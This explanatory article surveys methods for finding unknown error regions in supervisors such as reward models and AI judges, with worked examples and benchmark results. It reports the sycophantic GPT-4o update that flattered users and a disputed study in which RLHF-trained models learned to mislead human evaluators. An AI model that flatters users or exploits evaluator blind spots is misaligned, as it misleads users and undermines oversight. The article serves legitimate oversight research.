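# Finding a supervisor's unknown blind spots without labeled subgroups

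## What is a supervisor's blind spot, and why does average accuracy hide it?

Most machine learning models learn from labels. A label can be a verdict on an example ("correct" or "incorrect"), a score, or a preference between two answers. Whoever or whatever supplies the labels is the supervisor. It can be a person, but for language models it is often a reward model, which learns from people's preference judgments to score another model's answers, or an AI judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. The model that trains on the supervisor's labels is the student.

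Developers usually summarize a supervisor's mistakes with its average accuracy, the share of cases on which it is right. This average doesn't show where the mistakes fall. A supervisor has a blind spot when it is wrong far more often in some describable region of cases, such as long legal questions or programs that handle dates, than it is elsewhere. If someone already suspects a region, the check is simple in principle, since they can mark which examples belong to it and compute the accuracy there. Researchers call these marks subgroup labels. The problem is harder when nobody has thought of the region, because then no labels exist and an automatic method has to find it.

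### A worked example

Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 answers as correct or incorrect and is right on 96% of them, making 400 errors. Suppose also that 300 of the answers belong to one region, where the supervisor is right on only 20%.

| | Answers | Labeled rightly | Labeled wrongly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | 300 | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| Everything else | 9,700 | 9,540 | 160 | 98.4% |
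| Total | 10,000 | 9,600 | 400 | 96% |

The region holds 3% of the answers and 60% of the errors. Average accuracy weights each part of the data by its size, so getting every answer in the region wrong would lower the average by at most three percentage points. A supervisor whose 400 errors were spread evenly across the data, with about 12 in the region, would also score 96%.

If a developer trains a student on these labels and it learns to copy them exactly, it will score 100% when tested against the supervisor's labels. But it will also repeat all 240 errors in the blind spot, along with the other 160. A student that was right on every example would score only 96% on the same test, so it would look worse.

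### Random and systematic errors

Exact copying is the bad case, and how close a real student comes to it depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. An error is random when nothing about the example predicts it, as when a tired annotator presses the wrong key. It is systematic when it follows from some property of the example, so that similar examples get the same wrong label. The 240 errors in the blind spot are systematic. People make such errors as readily as models do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when they check the work of more capable AI models.

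Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study that used small language models to supervise larger ones, compared errors that a student can learn to reproduce with random errors, at equal supervisor accuracy. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes perfectly. That student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels considerably more often than those labels were right. In the other version, they flipped correct labels at random until the accuracy was the same. That student was substantially more accurate than the labels it learned from, because the random errors averaged out.

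In the same study, the researchers tested an extreme version of the first result by writing the supervisor's verdict into every prompt, which made copying trivial. On average, the new student closed about 0.2% of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels, compared with roughly 20% on the original tasks.

More encouragingly, when the errors came from real small models, larger students agreed with them less than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to human supervisors, since a model trained on vast amounts of human writing may find human mistakes easy to predict. Theory supports their doubt. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes squared error for a student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels. Such a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest.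 In the paper's small example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. Large language models are not linear learners, so the figures do not transfer. Still, a capable student can probably represent a region that a person can describe in a few words, so it is likely to inherit a supervisor's blind spot there.

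### Two cases

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes this to several changes that together weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favor an answer because it agrees with them.

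The checks before launch did not catch the problem. Evaluations on fixed test sets generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users preferred the winning version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The A/B test relied on ratings, preferences and usage, much the same judgment that had helped to train the model, so it was close to testing a student against its own supervisor's labels. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It later wrote that the testers "were picking up on a blind spot in our other evals and metrics."

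This region was already known, however. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its rival Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had no such test in its own launch process. It also didn't publish any count of how often user ratings had been wrong, so the case shows how a blind spot can get past a launch process but not how large this one was.

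Measuring a blind spot requires trusted labels, which come from a source more reliable than the supervisor and are usually expensive and scarce. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses two tasks that have such labels. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method in which a reward model learns to imitate human judgments and the student then trains to score well with it. The first task, QuALITY, asks questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Several readers with no time limit had already determined the right answers. The second, APPS, asks for short programs and supplies an average of 34 tests per problem.

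The researchers trained on QuALITY twice, once with a reward model built from general user preferences and once with one built from human ratings on QuALITY itself. On APPS, they rewarded a program only for passing the two easiest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which outputs were which. The QuALITY evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and the APPS evaluators were 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program.

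| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| APPS | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after RLHF. The evaluators had not become careless either. They spent slightly longer on programs than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first one.

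If these figures are right, average accuracy has a second weakness. It describes one mix of cases, and training changes that mix by pushing the student toward whatever the supervisor wrongly approves. In the worked example, if 30% of the student's answers fell in the blind spot instead of 3%, the supervisor's accuracy would drop from 96% to about 75%, even though the supervisor had not changed. The same concern applies to automatic supervisors. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that some AI judges reward answers consisting only of punctuation. It also notes that wrongful approvals a student can exploit may make training stall or collapse, while systematic wrongful rejections tend to delay it.

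The QuALITY figures are in dispute, though. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code never gave the reward model the passage it needed to judge the answers. It gave the student only a short opening excerpt, and they estimate that 86 to 88% of these excerpts did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they used a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes, RLHF with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original run had stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human study or retrain on APPS, although they found that the code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

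Wen's group defended withholding the passage in a reply that the critics printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of their post. The group argued that this imitates real evaluators, who have no time to check a long source, and that many training pipelines shorten their inputs. The critics argue more convincingly that this was not ordinary RLHF, and the size of the effect in a sound pipeline remains unknown. But nobody has challenged the measurement of the evaluators' errors on these particular outputs. A reward model that is not given the passage is also a supervisor with a very large blind spot, which includes every wrong answer that comes with a plausible argument.

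### From auditing models to auditing supervisors

Researchers built most of the tools for finding unknown regions of error to audit models, and they assumed the labels were correct. They were often looking for spurious correlations, where a feature predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a standard test case, Waterbirds, made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Waterbirds mostly appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one on land. A model trained in the usual way reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images but only 60.0% on the group where it did worst. When the task was to recognize hair color in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the misleading feature, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The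 lower figure in each pair is the worst-group accuracy, the usual measure for this problem, which can only be computed with subgroup labels.

Without subgroup labels, one has to search for blind spots. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share some property, and slice discovery is the automatic search for slices with high error. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. Models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. They therefore often fail on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. Hospital records may not note whether a drain is present. To find such a slice, a program typically starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to each example so that similar examples lie close together, and then looks for regions where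 errors are concentrated.

The search needs examples, a model's predictions, and labels that show which predictions are wrong. The same program can look for a supervisor's blind spots if the supervisor's labels replace the predictions and trusted labels are used to show which of them are wrong. Burns and colleagues noticed this connection in 2023, when they described learning from a weak supervisor as an especially hard debiasing problem, one with an unknown bias, and listed clustering and auditing among the methods that might apply.

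The substitution changes the difficulty. Eyuboglu and colleagues included slices with faulty labels in their tests, but set the error rate inside them at between 1% and 30%, so most labels in each slice were still right. In the worked example, 80% of the labels in the region are wrong, and a student that follows the majority there learns the error. Finding the blind spot then depends on what other information is available to locate the supervisor's errors, and we can distinguish three situations.

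In situation A, trusted labels exist for a sample of the cases. If an expert rechecked 1,000 of the 10,000 answers, chosen at random, they would find about 40 of the supervisor's errors, and about 24 of those would be among the roughly 30 sampled answers from the blind spot. A search for the blind spot could use these errors, but finding them takes the expert's time.

In situation B there are no trusted labels but several imperfect supervisors, for example two AI judges and a crowd worker. When two of them give opposite verdicts on the same answer, one must be wrong, but a blind spot that they all share produces no disagreement.

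In situation C, only one supervisor's labels exist. This may be common in the work that matters most. A commenter on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, pointed out that for many of the questions one would ask a human judge, there is no source of true answers to check the judge against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, predicts that errors will go undetected in AI safety research done by AI agents, because many of the tasks lack clear criteria and human judgment of them is systematically flawed. A search program can still run in situation C, but it can only find where the student disagrees with the supervisor's labels, so it will miss a blind spot that the student has copied.

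## How does clustering turn scattered errors into a blind spot?

The expert in situation A ends up with a list of about 40 errors. About 24 of them belong together, but nothing on the list marks them as a group, so the expert has not yet found a blind spot. Sorting the errors by severity may not help. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) examined the Amazon reviews on which a sentiment model had the highest loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. Almost all of these reviews were mislabeled, such as a complaint about a wasted purchase that came with four or five stars.

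Clustering shows which other examples each error resembles. A group of similar errors with few correct cases among them is a candidate blind spot.

### The general procedure

Most methods follow roughly these steps:

1. Take a labeled set that the model under test did not train on, and record its prediction and the correct label for each example. A deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly, as Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, so its few errors there reveal little about new cases. In an audit of a supervisor, its verdicts serve as the predictions.
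2. Compute an embedding of each example.
3. Optionally, compress the embedding to fewer dimensions, where clustering is usually easier and faster.
4. Group the examples so that the members of a group are similar and, in most methods, so that errors end up with other errors.
5. Rank the groups, so that a person sees the most suspicious ones first.
6. Describe the top groups in words, and test each description on new examples.

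### Choosing the embedding

The embedding determines which examples count as similar, so a poor choice in step 2 can ruin the later steps. One common choice is the last hidden layer of the model under test. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a good argument for it. The model computes its prediction from that layer alone, so if two kinds of examples in the same class had identical distributions there, the model would be equally accurate on both. When accuracy differs, the layer must therefore separate them to some degree, and a larger accuracy gap implies a clearer separation.

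This argument doesn't carry over to every supervisor. A person has no hidden layer that a program could read, and many AI judges are available only through an interface that returns text. For these supervisors, the embedding has to come from another model, which may not place their mistakes near one another.

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, takes its embedding from a model other than the one it audits. For photographs it uses CLIP, a model trained to place images near matching captions, and it needs only the audited model's predictions. In the researchers' comparisons on trained image models, outside embeddings generally worked better than the audited model's own layer. The advantage was much smaller for spurious correlations, probably because a model that relies on a misleading feature also represents it. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science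 of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, found that Domino worked better with the audited model's own layer than with CLIP on synthetic pictures of colored shapes. They suspect that CLIP suits photographs better because it learned from images on the web.

Recent methods for language models add information about the model's behavior to the embedding. *ProbeLLM* (2026) embeds each failed question together with signs of the failure, such as the model's answer and a checker's verdict. *AIA²* (2026) joins a text embedding to the model's weighted predictions, because text alone leaves out what the model does and predictions alone group unrelated inputs together. *FailureScope* (2026) finds that a record of which models fail a task is more useful for grouping failures than the task's wording. Someone with trusted labels and several AI judges could build the same kind of record by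 noting which judges get each item wrong.

### GEORGE and Spotlight

GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, assumes that a class such as "landbird" contains unlabeled subclasses, like landbirds over water. It first trains an ordinary classifier, then clusters the examples of each class separately by their activations in the classifier's last hidden layer. Before clustering, it usually compresses these activations with UMAP, which maps data to a few dimensions and is designed to keep neighbors together. It then trains a second classifier to do well on the cluster where it performs worst.

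In its basic form, GEORGE does not use errors until it has formed the clusters. But the researchers also offer an alternative to UMAP, called the loss component, which keeps a single number per example: its position along the direction that crosses the classifier's decision boundary. Clustering on this number comes close to picking out the examples the classifier got wrong. The researchers describe it as a crude but effective heuristic and used it for Waterbirds.

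Because GEORGE works within classes, it cannot return a blind spot that spans several of them. Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, can, and it doesn't divide up the whole dataset. It searches for one dense region of high loss at a time. It places a center μ in the embedding and gives each example i, at position xᵢ, a weight that falls with distance:

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

The number τ sets how narrow the region is. An optimizer adjusts μ and τ to maximize the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ / Σkᵢ, where kᵢ is the weight of example i and ℓᵢ is its loss. The weights must add up to at least a chosen size S so that the region can't shrink to the single worst example. The search starts with a region covering the whole dataset and gradually narrows it. To find another region, the program lowers the losses of the examples already covered and searches again.

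Nobody had labeled the Amazon reviews by language, but the first region Spotlight returned consisted of Spanish reviews. The model had consistently rated them as negative because it had learned sentiment only from English sentences.

The choice of S matters. D'Eon and colleagues tried values from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest regions were too selective to show a common theme and the largest were too broad, so they settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. In the previous section's worked example, the blind spot held 300 of 10,000 answers. With S at 5%, the weights would have to add up to 500. Since no weight can exceed 1, the region would have to include at least 200 answers from outside the blind spot.

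### Domino and PlaneSpot

Domino divides up the whole dataset again, but it treats the errors as part of the data that the clusters must fit. It uses a mixture model, which assumes that each example comes from one of several slices. Every slice has its own location and spread in the embedding, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions. The program chooses these so as to maximize the log-likelihood:

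ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The outer sum runs over examples and the inner sum over slices. P(Sⱼ) is the share of the data in slice j, zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ is its correct label, and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. Within each slice, the embedding, label and prediction are treated as independent, and P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

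The exponent γ is the error weight. When it is 0, labels and predictions have no effect and only similarity matters. As it grows, a slice that mixes errors with correct cases, or wrongful approvals with wrongful rejections, fits the data worse. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 and advise users to lower it when slices look incoherent and raise it when they contain too few errors.

Domino starts each slice with examples that nearly all share one combination of label and prediction, because starting from the embeddings alone gave slices with mixed types of error. After fitting 25 slices, it ranks them by how much the mix of predictions in each slice differs from the mix of correct labels. This ranking would miss a slice with equal numbers of wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, because the two mixes would match. A high γ makes such a slice less likely, since it pushes the two types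 of error into separate slices.

Appending each example's loss to its embedding and running an ordinary clustering program often fails, according to Eyuboglu and colleagues, probably because the other dimensions outweigh the loss. PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, avoids this problem by compressing the embedding first. It takes the images of one class and reduces their representations in the model's last hidden layer to two dimensions with scvis, a tool biologists had used to identify cell types. It then adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, multiplied by a weight w, and fits a mixture of Gaussians. It chooses the number of clusters using a standard criterion that penalizes extra ones.

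In their experiments, the researchers set w to only 0.025 on a map with sides of length 1, so confidence gets little weight. Leaving it out still made the search clearly worse.

PlaneSpot ranks its clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, which favors large clusters with high error rates. In the worked example, the blind spot would score 0.8 × 240 = 192. The rest of the data, taken as one group, would score about 0.016 × 160, or less than 3.

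### How the error weight changes the clusters

Suppose an expert has found that ten programs are all wrong, so they all have the same trusted label. Each program's embedding is a single number from 1 to 10 that rises with the amount of date handling. The supervisor wrongly approves four programs. The three with embeddings from 8 to 10 form a blind spot for dates, while the one with an embedding of 1 is a random slip.

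| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor approves? | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Domino's likelihood is easy to compute by hand with a few simplifications. We allow two slices, assign each program wholly to one, give the slices equal prior weight and fix their variance at 1. Maximizing the likelihood then means minimizing a distance penalty plus γ times a mixing penalty. The distance penalty is half the sum of squared distances between each program and the average position of its slice. The mixing penalty adds −ln(p) for each program, where p is the share of its slice that received the same verdict as that program.

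One split puts positions 1 to 7 in the first slice and 8 to 10 in the second. The squared distances add up to 28 in the first slice and 2 in the second, so the distance cost is 15. In the first slice, each of the six rejected programs adds −ln(6/7), about 0.15, and the approved one adds −ln(1/7), about 1.95. The second slice is pure and adds nothing, so the mixing cost is 2.87.

| Split | Distance cost | Mixing cost | Total at γ = 0 | Total at γ = 3 | Total at γ = 10 |
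|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 and 6–10 | 10.0 | 5.87 | 10.0 | 27.6 | 68.7 |
| 1–7 and 8–10 | 15.0 | 2.87 | 15.0 | 23.6 | 43.7 |
| 2–7 and 1, 8–10 | 33.8 | 0 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 33.8 |

At γ = 0, the optimal split divides the programs down the middle, and the blind spot shares its slice with two programs that the supervisor judged correctly. At γ = 3, one slice contains exactly the blind spot. At γ = 10, that slice also includes the random slip because purity matters more than position, so "programs that handle dates" no longer describes it.

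Adding a third slice would fix this even at γ = 10, because the slip would get its own slice and the three date programs would be together again. The right error weight therefore depends on the number of slices. It also depends on the embedding. Domino often uses 128 dimensions, and each adds a term to the distance, so a γ of 10 has far less influence there than in this example.

### Compactness without a fixed shape

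Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot all describe a region by its center and spread. These may describe a blind spot poorly if it has a shape such as a long curved band. MCSD, a method from Yu and colleagues, therefore measures coherence by linking each example to its k nearest neighbors in an outside embedding. A slice is compact if its members have many links to one another, even when its two ends are far apart.

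MCSD gives every example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights to maximize

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where ℓᵢ is again the loss and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbors and 0 otherwise. The first term favors high loss and the second favors compactness, with λ setting the balance. The weights may add up to at most a share α of the dataset. The program returns the examples with the highest weights, and to find another slice it removes these and runs again.

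MCSD needs only a loss, so it isn't limited to models that sort examples into classes. Yu and colleagues applied it to a model that detects pedestrians in driving scenes, and it returned a slice of night scenes. It could also be useful for reward models, which give scores. If trusted scores existed for some answers, the gap between them and the reward model's scores could serve as the loss.

One drawback is that the user fixes the size of the slice in advance. Yu and colleagues prove that some optimal solution uses the full allowance α, and MCSD always returns that many examples. If the real blind spot is smaller, the slice also includes examples from outside it.

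### Where the search can fail

An embedding may not separate the region. This happened with GEORGE on the celebrity photographs, where the neglected group was blond men and the default clusters did not match the real subclasses. Sohoni and colleagues got much better clusters there with embeddings from a model trained on a huge collection of images, but these embeddings made the results worse on their other three datasets.

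A more serious problem for anyone with an unknown blind spot is that GEORGE's automatic criterion did not reliably identify the better embedding. The criterion is the Silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The outside embedding scored lower on every dataset, including the one where it worked better. The researchers note that a small set with subgroup labels would settle the choice, but nobody has such labels for a subgroup they haven't thought of.

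Even with a good embedding, clustering can merge two blind spots into one. Plumb and colleagues found that such merging explained a significant part of the failures of all four methods they tested, including their own. They examined the ten cases in which PlaneSpot had merged blind spots most heavily. In eight of them, a person could easily see the blind spots as separate groups on the two-dimensional map, so the problem was the clustering, not the embedding. Someone reading a merged cluster may look for one cause when there are two.

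Clustering can also split one blind spot into several groups. Plumb and colleagues describe a model that did poorly on pictures of ties without people. Pictures of cats wearing ties formed a separate group from the rest, so a program would probably return the blind spot in pieces and a person would have to join them. In a small experiment in *HiBug2* (2025), which builds slices from combinations of named tags, repairing one slice also improved the model on overlapping slices, so slices reported separately may share the same fault.

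Having too few or too many clusters causes problems. With too few, a small blind spot disappears into a large group of correct cases. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering programs missed small clusters even when these were well separated. To fix this, they split each cluster into five and keep the pieces that aren't tiny and score better than they did before the split.

If there are too many clusters, some will have high error rates by chance. Suppose we divide the expert's 1,000 answers into 100 clusters of ten, and the 4% of errors are spread at random. About six clusters would still contain two or more errors, an error rate of at least 20%. A program that ranks clusters by error rate would put these six at the top, though none would be a blind spot. One has to measure a cluster's error rate again on fresh examples before trusting it.

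Small blind spots are harder to find by clustering. A blind spot with 0.3% of the cases would contribute only about three of the 1,000 rechecked answers, too few for any clustering method to work well. Several methods also set a minimum size to avoid mistaking noise for a blind spot. Plumb and colleagues observed small blind spots that appeared in the two-dimensional map only as scattered outliers, which a Gaussian cloud describes badly. They also found that two settings of Spotlight's minimum size did equally well on average but succeeded on different blind spots. If one supervisor has both broad and narrow blind spots, a single setting may not find them all.

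Wrong labels in the set used for checking create a related problem. Sohoni and colleagues randomly mislabeled a fixed share of the examples in each subclass. GEORGE still worked after they made it discard small clusters, but only when a class had fewer mislabeled examples than its smallest subclass had members. Beyond that point, it becomes hard to tell a real subclass from a collection of mistakes. Finding a supervisor's rare blind spots therefore requires very clean trusted labels.

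The last step, describing a cluster, can go wrong even when the cluster is real. *Domino* takes the cluster's average embedding, subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class, and returns the closest match among thousands of candidate phrases. *ProbeLLM* has a language model write the description from typical members of the cluster and contrasting pairs at its edge.

A cluster's description may cover far more cases than the cluster does. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a program returned only the other 10%, the model would seem to always fail on such pictures. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) makes the same criticism of slice discovery in general, because models that do badly on a discovered slice often do not do badly on the complete concept.

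Plumb and colleagues show how to check the description of a blind spot by collecting new pictures from the web. Earlier work had suggested that an image model recognized tench, a kind of fish, by the hands holding it, which would make tench without people a blind spot. The model was right on all 40 new pictures of tench held by people and on 39 of 40 in nets, but on only 35 of 40 underwater. "Tench underwater" therefore seems to be the better description, although a difference of five pictures in 40 is weak evidence.

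### Clustering by named concepts

The dimensions of an ordinary embedding have no names, so each cluster has to be described afterwards, and the description may miss the real cause. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model. Such a model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a picture of a skin lesion. It then predicts the final label from these concepts alone, so even a wrong label is computed from named concepts.

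CB-SLICE first finds the concepts that most influence the model's mistakes. For each mistake and each concept, it sets the concept to absent and then to present, and measures how much the final prediction changes each time. It averages the two changes, weighting each by the probability the model had assigned to that value. For every class, it keeps the concepts with the largest average effect.

It then clusters only the misclassified examples, using a mixture of Gaussians over the model's confidence in the remaining concepts. Two extra terms in the objective reward clusters whose members match one another in both the true and the predicted values of these concepts. To explain a cluster, the program again changes one concept at a time and reports those that most affect which cluster an example belongs to.

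In one test, the model had to add two handwritten digits. CB-SLICE returned a cluster in which the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and therefore gave 5 instead of 6. In other clusters, the model predicted all the reported concepts correctly but still gave the wrong answer. Konforti and colleagues attribute these errors to combinations of concepts that were rare in training. Fixing them calls for more examples of those combinations, not better recognition of any single concept.

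However, the method can only name causes that are already on the list. Suppose the list for Waterbirds contained only parts of birds, such as bills and wings. The bottleneck model might still make mistakes on landbirds over water, because the water could distort its predictions about wings or bills. CB-SLICE might even group these mistakes, but it would report wings and bills as the explanation. A person looking at the pictures could notice the water, but CB-SLICE could not report it because water isn't on the list. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the concept annotations must be complete, accurate, and able to describe the failure.

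In the CB-SLICE benchmarks, the list of concepts already included the cause of the errors. For Waterbirds, the list had 112 concepts for parts of birds, plus the background. For the handwritten digits, most pairs of ones were colored red to create a spurious correlation, and "red" was added to the list. The experiments therefore test whether CB-SLICE can pick the cause from such a list. It can discover a new combination of listed concepts or an unexpected confusion between two of them, but not a property that nobody listed.

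A supervisor's unknown blind spot may well depend on such a property. Generating the concepts automatically would make the list longer, but it wouldn't guarantee that the list includes the cause. Konforti and colleagues generated concepts automatically for a benchmark of cat and dog photographs, but they still supplied that dataset's misleading features, "indoor" and "outdoor", separately. Applying CB-SLICE to a person or an AI judge would also require training a bottleneck model to imitate their verdicts, and the model's mistakes would combine theirs with its own.

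## How often does slice discovery find the real blind spots?

Measuring how often a method finds the real blind spots requires a complete list of them, which nobody has for an ordinary model. Some early evaluations only measured the error rate or the size of the groups that a method returned. Plumb and colleagues point out that this proves little, because a random handful of misclassified images has an error rate of 100% and may have nothing else in common. Other researchers plant blind spots in a model, or use a dataset with well-known ones, and check whether a method returns them.

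### Measures of success

The most common measure is precision at 10. For each returned group, the researcher takes the ten examples that fit the group best and counts how many belong to a given true blind spot. The blind spot's score is the highest share in any group, so 0.5 means that five of the ten examples in the best-matching group belong to that blind spot.

Precision at 10 doesn't measure how much of the blind spot the group contains. In one of Domino's published examples, the true slice was people wearing glasses, but Domino returned men wearing glasses. All of these images belong to the slice, so the precision is perfect. Plumb and colleagues warn that a user who saw them might wrongly conclude that the model has a gender bias.

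They therefore use two other measures, the discovery rate and the false discovery rate. A returned group belongs to a blind spot if enough of its members, say 80%, lie inside that blind spot. A blind spot counts as found if the groups that belong to it together contain enough of its cases, again say 80%. The discovery rate is the share of true blind spots that a method finds. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no true blind spot.

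Suppose a program searches for the blind spot of 300 answers from the first section's worked example and returns three groups that don't overlap:

| Group | Answers | Answers in the blind spot | Share | Belongs to the blind spot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 135 | 90% | yes |
| 2 | 100 | 30 | 30% | no |
| 3 | 120 | 114 | 95% | yes |

Groups 1 and 3 together contain 249 of the blind spot's 300 answers, or 83%, so the program has found the blind spot and its discovery rate is 1. Neither group would have been enough alone. Group 2 is a false discovery, so the false discovery rate is one in three. A single group containing just ten answers from the blind spot would get a perfect score for precision at 10, although it would miss the other 290.

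In their own experiments, Plumb and colleagues count false discoveries only among the top-ranked groups that a method needed to reach its discovery rate. They also leave out models for which the method found nothing. The false discovery rates below are therefore somewhat understated.

### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues released Domino and the first large benchmark for slice discovery in 2022. The benchmark contains 1,235 tests on everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each test combines a dataset, a model and at least one labeled slice on which the model does badly. Some slices are rare in the training data, making up 1% to 10% of their class. Others go against a correlation the model learned, and the rest have unusually many wrong labels.

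Many of the models were real networks, which may have weaknesses besides the labeled slice. A method that found one of those other weaknesses would be counted as failing. The researchers therefore also simulated predictions whose errors were random everywhere outside the slice. With these simulated models and the best embeddings, Domino's average precision at 10 was 0.57 on everyday photographs, 0.70 on the brain recordings and 0.77 on the X-rays.

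Overall, Domino identified 36% of the slices, while earlier methods identified at most about 23%. For everyday photographs, its top-ranked description was the slice's exact name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on the type of slice.

A baseline that simply sorted the examples by their combination of correct label and prediction beat Domino's clustering on the correlation slices in these photographs. This probably worked because the type of error already reveals such slices. If a model recognizes birds by the sky behind them, its false alarms will mostly be pictures of sky without birds.

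Even the best method of 2022 missed almost two thirds of the slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warned that tools like Domino could give people a false sense of security. The tests were easier than many real audits in one respect because, according to Plumb and colleagues, each model had only one planted blind spot.

### SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues generated their own images so that they would know their models' blind spots completely. Their benchmark, SpotCheck, draws simple pictures of shapes and text that vary in size, color and texture, and trains a network to decide whether a picture contains a square. Each model has one to three blind spots, and five to seven features define each one, for example a speckled background, a striped square of a certain color and some text.

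The blind spots were created by giving every training image inside them the wrong label. This closely resembles training a student on the labels of a supervisor that is always wrong in one region and always right elsewhere. The trained models copied the error almost perfectly, with about 99% accuracy outside the blind spots and close to 0% inside them.

The researchers also tried weaker ways of creating blind spots in 50 models. When they flipped a random half of the labels in a region, 36 models learned all the intended blind spots, compared with five when they flipped 30%. When they left the region out of the training data, the models still performed about as well there as elsewhere, so this method never worked. These results fit the earlier distinction between random and systematic errors.

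The test images kept their correct labels, so SpotCheck corresponds to situation A with a trusted label for every test case. If the test images had also carried the faulty supervisor's labels, the students' mistakes in the blind spots would not have shown up as errors.

Plumb and colleagues compared Spotlight, Domino, PlaneSpot and Barlow, an earlier method that divides the data with a decision tree. They gave the methods only pictures with squares, so every error was a missed square. Each method could return up to ten groups.

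The researchers then repeated the experiment on COCO, a large collection of photographs in which people have labeled everyday objects. The networks learned to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted blind spots included "zebras" and "elephants with people". The planting did not always work, so the researchers kept only the 65 of 90 models that missed the target at least 20 percentage points more often inside every planted blind spot than outside. They lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50% because the task was harder.

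| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic images | False discovery rate, synthetic images | Discovery rate, COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

On photographs, the best method missed about half of the planted blind spots, even with looser thresholds and all test labels correct. The drop from synthetic images may be partly because the blind spots could be less severe. The models for synthetic images were wrong on nearly every case in a blind spot, while a COCO model needed only a 20-point gap to stay in the experiment, which leaves fewer errors to cluster.

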